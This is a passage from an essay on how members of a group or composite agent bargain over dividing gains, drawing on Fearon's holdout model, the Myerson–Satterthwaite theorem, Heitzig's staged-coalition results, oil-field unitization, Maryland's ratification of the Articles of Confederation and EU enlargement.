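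Captains who can remove a leader might demand more than the leader promised. In Myerson's model, their shared expectations determine how much they demand. If they expect equal shares, each new captain takes more from the others, and the group they form is smaller (18 captains instead of 30 in the example). Members who create a strong means of enforcement should therefore agree on when they may use it, or they could use it to renegotiate the division.

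Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, make a related argument about dictatorships. Parties, legislatures and advisory councils can help a dictator's allies overcome secrecy and make power-sharing agreements more reliable. But the agreements last only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If power becomes too unequal for that threat to be credible, Boix and Svolik argue, the institutions will stop working or break down.

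Written rules have the same weakness if the people who must enforce them have their own interests. *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* (2024) uses this to explain why similar constitutions can restrain a leader in one place and fail in another. For example, B might have the right to object when A takes from C, but stay quiet if A offers B a share of what it takes.

If an acquisition leaves B and C able to respond quickly, shared records, regular checks and the value of future cooperation may be enough to protect them. An acquisition that could end their power to respond needs stronger safeguards, which must be in place before A gets the new resources. The members could use a jointly built system to divide the gains, or leave B and C in control of something that A can't replace. Otherwise, they would have to make it impossible for A to take more than the 30 units it is due,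 since no later punishment would deter it. If they can't arrange any of these safeguards, B and C have good reason to veto the acquisition.

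## When the members cannot agree on the division

Ada and Ben can now hold each other to a bargain, but they still have to agree on how to divide the harvest. Ada proposes 6 of the new field's 10 sacks for herself and 4 for Ben, and Ben proposes the reverse. Both would gain from either split, but neither gives way, and the planting season passes without an agreement.

The main objection to advance agreements is that they only move the quarrel over the harvest to an earlier date. The earlier date helps in one way, because neither partner can exploit seed that is still in the other's store. But if the partners deadlock before planting, nothing gets planted, whereas a quarrel at harvest still leaves them a crop to divide.

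### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

The better an agreement will hold, the more reason its parties have to fight over the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues this using a model of two states that first choose between two deals and then live under the one they chose. Each state prefers a different deal and holds out until one of them gives in. Holding out would be pointless if neither deal could be enforced, but if both could be, the winner would enjoy the terms it preferred for as long as the deal lasted.

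Suppose the field will yield 10 sacks every year, after setting aside seed. Ben gets 4 a year if he gives in and 6 if Ada does. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the 2 extra sacks a year are worth 20 sacks today, but he forgoes 4 sacks for each year he holds out. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if he thinks Ada will give in at a rate of more than 20 percent a year. The same is true for Ada. In equilibrium, each gives in at a rate of 20 percent a year, which leaves the other indifferent between holding out and giving in, and they can expect to wait two and a half years.

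In general, the expected wait is

$$T=\frac{x-y}{r\,\left[1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)\right]}$$

where the total gain per year is 1, $x$ and $y$ are the shares that side 1 would get under its preferred deal and the other side's, and $r$ is the discount rate. Each $c_i$ is what a side loses per year without a deal, on top of the missed gain. For Ada and Ben, with no such extra losses, the formula gives:

| Discount rate | Value today of 2 extra sacks a year | Expected wait |
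|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 sacks | 1.25 years |
| 10% | 20 sacks | 2.5 years |
| 5% | 40 sacks | 5 years |
| 2% | 100 sacks | 12.5 years |

Patient members keep promises more easily but take longer to agree on what to promise. But they also mind each year of waiting less, so waiting destroys the same share of the field's value in every row, one fifth. Ben and Ada each do no better on average than by giving in at once and taking 4 sacks a year, so the 2 sacks a year they were fighting over are wasted. The model also has less wasteful equilibria, in which one side may give in immediately.

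Fearon finds that states settle sooner if the gains from cooperating will soon run out. Ada and Ben could likewise try to settle sooner by agreeing on one harvest at a time, so that winning the argument is worth only 2 sacks. But this agreement wouldn't protect Ben's share of the second harvest, which he would have to bargain over after he had already drained the field and built the fences.

Holding out can also show that a side loses little by going without a deal. It is more convincing than simply saying so, because a side that loses more will give in sooner. In a second version of the model, each side knows its own loss from going without a deal but not the other side's. Suppose these losses could be anywhere from 1 to 2 a year, the better deal is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, and the discount rate is 10 percent. A side that loses 1.5 a year will hold out for about 4 years, and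 one that loses 1.1 will hold out for about 17, unless the other gives in first.

Both versions allow only two deals, and this restriction affects the outcome. Standard bargaining theory predicts that Ada and Ben would settle immediately if they could propose any split and knew each other's position. With private information, the theory allows both quick agreement and long standoffs. Fearon cites work by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which standoffs occur under almost any bargaining procedure when each side is unsure how stubborn the other is.

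Studies of real negotiations suggest that governments argue more about terms than about cheating. For example, researchers found little sign that fear of cheating had held up the talks at the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But governments that expect a deal to collapse rarely start serious talks, so researchers don't see those cases.

### When each member's stake is private

Ada and Ben know that the field would benefit them both, but in other cases members may be unsure even of that. Suppose Ada wants to flood Ben's meadow to make a millpond. Only Ben knows what the meadow is worth to him, and only Ada knows what the pond is worth to her. As far as the other can tell, each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 sacks. They should make the pond whenever it is worth more to her than the meadow is to him.

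Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can guarantee this result. Their theorem applies to a buyer and a seller of a single object, under these conditions:

- Both can pay in money, and neither minds risk.
- Their values are independent of each other, and each could fall anywhere within a range. The two ranges overlap.
- Each can refuse to take part after learning their own value.
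- Nobody outside adds money to the deal.

The proof covers every possible way of bargaining. Any set of rules could be replaced by a go-between who asks both sides for their true values and then does what their own strategies would have done. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which neither side gains by lying. Ben must do at least as well by being honest as by exaggerating the value of his meadow, and Ada must do at least as well by being honest as by understating the value of the pond. The rewards needed to keep them both honest add up to more than the deal brings in. Here an outsider would have to put in 2 sacks on average, which equals the average gain from getting every decision right.

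Without that subsidy, the best they can do is make the pond only when it is worth at least 3 sacks more than the meadow. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves this. Ada and Ben each write down a price, and if hers is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If the meadow is worth 5 sacks to Ben and the pond is worth 7 to Ada, he asks for 6.33 and she offers 5.67, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 2 sacks.

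They could also let an outsider set the price at 6 and trade only if both accept:

| Procedure | Share of worthwhile deals that go ahead | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal, with an outside subsidy | 100% | 2.00 sacks |
| Each writes down a price | 56% | 1.69 sacks |
| An outsider sets a price of 6 | 50% | 1.50 sacks |

Writing down prices blocks nearly half of the worthwhile deals but loses only 16 percent of the gain, because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. The fixed price does slightly worse, but it gives neither side a reason to lie. That advantage depends on there being only one thing to trade. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that a fixed price avoids the impossibility for a single object, as long as one counts only the trades that both sides want at that price. The impossibility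 returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods, as there would be if members bargained over grain, water and votes together.

The theorem doesn't explain every deadlock. If everyone knew that the meadow was worth at most 5 and the pond at least 7, a price of 6 would always work. The same goes for a field that everyone knows will yield 10 sacks for 4 sacks of seed. There can also be exceptions when only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so at a price of 2 they trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher.

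Members might also avoid deadlock by agreeing before they know what they will want. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed procedures that reach efficient decisions without a subsidy, but someone who knows how much they value the outcome may expect to lose by taking part. Members who sign up earlier could accept that risk, since on average there is a gain to share. They would have to stay bound after learning what they want, so this relies on the kind of enforcement that makes haggling over the terms worthwhile.

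### Reaching a full agreement in steps

Members of a larger group can agree in stages, with two signing first and the rest joining later. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies this process using the example of countries that link their carbon markets. An agreement can contain earlier agreements, and everyone it covers must consent to it. Cancelling an agreement also cancels any larger one that contains it. Each time members sign, they divide the surplus the new agreement creates over the situation just before it.

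That last rule makes the order of signing important. In one of the examples, three identical members would receive the following in each period:

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B sign, C stays out | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| All three sign at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A and B sign, then C joins | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

C wants A and B to sign first, and each of them wants to be in C's place. All three gain from a full agreement by any route, but they disagree about which to take.

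Once the members reach a full agreement, it lasts. Heitzig proved that this holds regardless of how much they care about the future, and whether cancelling requires the consent of every signatory or only one. If everyone must consent, all of them would have to expect to gain by leaving, but no other arrangement has a larger total to share. If one signatory can cancel, any break-up that tempts a member after the full agreement was also available to that member just before it, so the member would have chosen it then instead of signing.

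This guarantee is limited because the model leaves out members who stay in an agreement but cheat, members who leave on their own while the others stay together, and signatories who reopen negotiations over the shares. Its payoffs are also fixed, whereas an acquisition can change what each member can demand.

The members eventually reach a full agreement if there are only three of them, apart from some cases with exact ties. They also do so if they care little enough about the future and every agreement benefits those who sign it. Larger groups of patient members reach one if cancelling requires everyone's consent and each member prefers even its worst full agreement to its best partial one. This last condition fails if a member does very well out of some partial agreement, and the group then may or may not reach a full one.

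### Dividing this year's surplus or the long-run surplus

The result can depend on which surplus the members divide. Suppose A, B and C now receive 20, 35 and 35 per period, and a full agreement would raise the total from 90 to 120. Suppose also that A's weak position is temporary, and that if the talks go on, A expects to average 36 per period while B and C expect 33 each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
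| Receives now | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Expects on average if talks continue | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| Full agreement, dividing the gain over current payoffs | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Full agreement, dividing the gain over expected payoffs | 42 | 39 | 39 |

Under the first way of dividing, signing would raise A's income immediately, but A refuses because it can do better by waiting. Under the second, all three do better by signing than by continuing to talk. In Heitzig's model, when the members divide the long-run surplus, joining a lasting full agreement always raises every member's long-run payoff. If the signatories of every smaller agreement are also, as a group, no worse off in the long run for having signed it, n members reach full agreement in at most n − 1 steps. This holds even if the members are very patient and any signatory can cancel.

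Without that extra condition, a long-run division may not be enough. Two members might both gain from a full agreement today and still prefer to make some other move first. The members also have to agree on how the talks would otherwise go, which gives A a reason to exaggerate its prospects.

An earlier version of the model seemed to show that four members could keep signing and cancelling forever without reaching a full agreement. A and B signed, then C and D signed, then A and B cancelled, then C and D cancelled, and the cycle began again. The members received an average of 180 per period, when a full agreement would have brought them 256. Each member would have preferred some full agreement to the cycle, but the terms depended on who was ahead when they signed, and whoever would have lost under those terms refused.

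That example relied on a weaker definition of when a move is worth making, and it fails under the current one. Members now compare each move with what the talks would otherwise bring, and any of them can press to stay put. In a cycle with a fixed order, each member's prospects must fall at some point, since they return to where they started. A member facing that fall would rather stay, and the model gives its preferred option some chance of happening, which breaks the cycle. Any cycle would therefore have to involve chance, and nobody knows whether a random cycle can prevent agreement forever. In simulations where members sometimes made mistakes, the old cycle took up as much as 18 percent of the time, but it almost disappeared as mistakes became rare.

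All these results assume that members can pay each other any amount. Without this assumption, a full agreement would still last, but the group could get stuck permanently in a partial one, because those who gained from a full agreement couldn't compensate those who lost. Heitzig notes that a limit on payments could also help, since breakaway groups rely on large payments too. The part of a mind that cares about a career and the part that cares about music may have no way to compensate each other, in which case the proofs give little reason to expect them to reach a full agreement.

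Patience is a problem here for much the same reason as in Fearon's model. If members lose almost nothing by holding another round of talks, they might as well wait for better terms. Negotiating faster has the same effect, so software agents that can exchange proposals within seconds would be among the most patient negotiators. If they divide the surplus period by period and any of them can cancel, nobody has proved whether they will always reach a full agreement.

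Heitzig suggests that such agents divide the long-run surplus and put up deposits that they can't recover without the others' consent, to make leaving harder. The paper also warns that this is safe in the model only because its members never make mistakes and their circumstances never change. Otherwise, members can get stuck in a bad agreement.

### Oil companies that could not agree on shares

The American oil companies that had to agree on shares in a jointly run field faced most of these difficulties at once. Libecap and Wiggins explain that the companies had to fix their shares permanently. Once a single operator runs a field, it closes some wells and uses others to pump in water or gas, so nobody can tell whose land the oil came from. A company that thought the others had undervalued its lease could not correct the mistake later, so its only option was to refuse to sign.

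Small companies with one very productive lease were the most likely to hold out. A large company with many leases on a field might gain by delaying on one, but it would lose on the others as the pressure fell. Paying the holdouts to join rarely worked, because every company had reason to claim that its private records showed a richer lease. The companies usually agreed only late in a field's life, when they had less to disagree about but also much less to gain.

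Failing to agree was expensive. An industry journal estimated in 1957 that companies recovered 44 percent of the oil from fully unitized fields and 39 percent from partly unitized ones. For a fairly small field of 100 million barrels, the difference was worth more than $15 million. After Oklahoma forced the remaining companies on the West Cement Medrano field to join the unit, output was about 70,000 barrels a day higher by 1951 than it would otherwise have been.

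Some members may have refused because they correctly judged that they would lose under the contract, so a refusal is weak evidence that a member is holding out for more. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that unitization doesn't always create a surplus, because its contracts are incomplete and the parties can end up blocking each other's use of the field. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, examine why voluntary unitization may not work when a field contains both oil and gas.

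Oil companies also differ from the members of a composite agent in that they could go on pumping separately, and a state government could overrule them. The parts of a mind share one body and the same hours, so they can't act separately, and usually no one can overrule them.

### Maryland and the European Union

In 1777 Congress sent the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, to the thirteen states, all of which had to ratify it. By early 1779, only Maryland had not. It refused because several states, above all Virginia, claimed huge areas of land to the west, while Maryland had no claims there. Its legislature feared that Virginia would sell the land, keep its own taxes low and draw people away from Maryland. Like B and C, Maryland worried about how a new resource would change the balance between members.

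Congress promised in October 1780 that any land the states gave up would be used for their common benefit and formed into new states. Virginia offered its claims north of the Ohio River in January 1781, and Maryland's delegates signed the Articles of Confederation on March 1. Maryland had got the disputed land moved into common ownership without winning a larger share for itself, although Virginia didn't complete the transfer until 1784.

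The deadlock did less harm than it might have because Congress was already running the war without a ratified constitution. British raids in the Chesapeake also gave Maryland a reason to settle that was unrelated to land. A composite agent whose members disagree about an acquisition may have no working arrangement to fall back on and no common enemy. The Native American nations who lived on much of the land had no vote in these decisions.

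The European Union needs the consent of every member to admit a new one. Before Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Greece threatened to block them because they would compete with Greek farmers and with Greece for EU funds. In 1985 the members agreed on a seven-year programme of grants and loans for their Mediterranean regions, including about 2 billion ecus (European currency units) for Greece.

When ten more countries joined the European Union in 2004, existing members could keep out their workers for up to seven years, and only Britain, Ireland and Sweden opened their labour markets fully at the start. Farmers in the new member states initially received direct payments at 25 percent of the full rate. The political scientist Christina Schneider argues that such transition periods made enlargement possible by shifting some of its gains to the existing members that expected to lose from it.

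This solution depended on newcomers who would accept less than equal treatment. The candidates could refuse to join, but they had no vote inside the Union on the terms it offered them, and they valued membership enough to accept those terms. If A, B and C want to acquire a field or a machine, there is no newcomer, so any compensation for B has to come from A or C, and both have a veto.

### What members can do when talks fail

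Suppose A demands 45 of the 90 units that the acquisition would yield, and B and C demand 30 each. Their demands add up to 105, and none of them will accept less.

They could try **a smaller acquisition**. If A and C could produce 50 units from contributions of 10 each, they would gain 30 instead of the 60 available to all three. B would keep what it has but miss out on the 20 it could have gained from an equal split. The group would also pay to maintain awkward boundaries, as the oil companies did when they drilled wells just to keep their oil apart. A and C would still need B's permission to go ahead on their own, unless they could use resources that B has no say over.

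With **compensation**, the member who most wants the acquisition gives the others something in return for their agreement. If A needs the machine this year and the others can wait, A could lower its demand to 30 to settle the dispute. But if members learn that they gain by seeming reluctant, they will all seem reluctant next time. Compensation also requires A to have something the others want.

**An outside arbiter** could award 30 to each member. A would then get less than it wanted, and everyone would lose if the arbiter misjudged what the acquisition is worth. Members should be willing to appoint an arbiter if its awards must at least cover each member's contribution and losses, because none of them could then end up below its fallback. But the arbiter would have to know those losses, and members would have a reason to overstate them.

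A weaker consent rule can leave whoever loses the vote worse off. If two of the three members could decide, A and B might take 45 each and leave C 10 units poorer. A safer rule would let a majority choose the division but not push any member below its fallback. C could then no longer hold out for a larger share, but it would keep the protection a veto is supposed to give.

Oklahoma often used a weaker rule than unanimity. Its 1945 law let 85 percent of the interests in a field force the rest to join, and the state lowered the threshold to 63 percent in 1951. Libecap and Wiggins found that 134 of the 261 Oklahoma fields in their sample had gone ahead without unanimous approval. In Texas, small producers blocked a compulsory law for decades because it would have ended their advantage under state rules, which let them drill more wells per acre than their larger neighbours. Members who benefit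 from a veto will probably use it against any proposal to abolish it, so a group that wants a weaker rule should adopt it before anyone knows who will be in the minority.

If none of these works, the members do not expand. This does the most harm to the members with the most to gain. It hardly harms a member that was already doing well, so that member can hold out. But sometimes the members are right not to expand, because the acquisition would yield less than they put in. From the outside, this case can look like a quarrel over shares, since in both the members' demands add up to more than there is to divide. Asking each member for the lowest share it would accept would show which case it is, if members had no reason to exaggerate.
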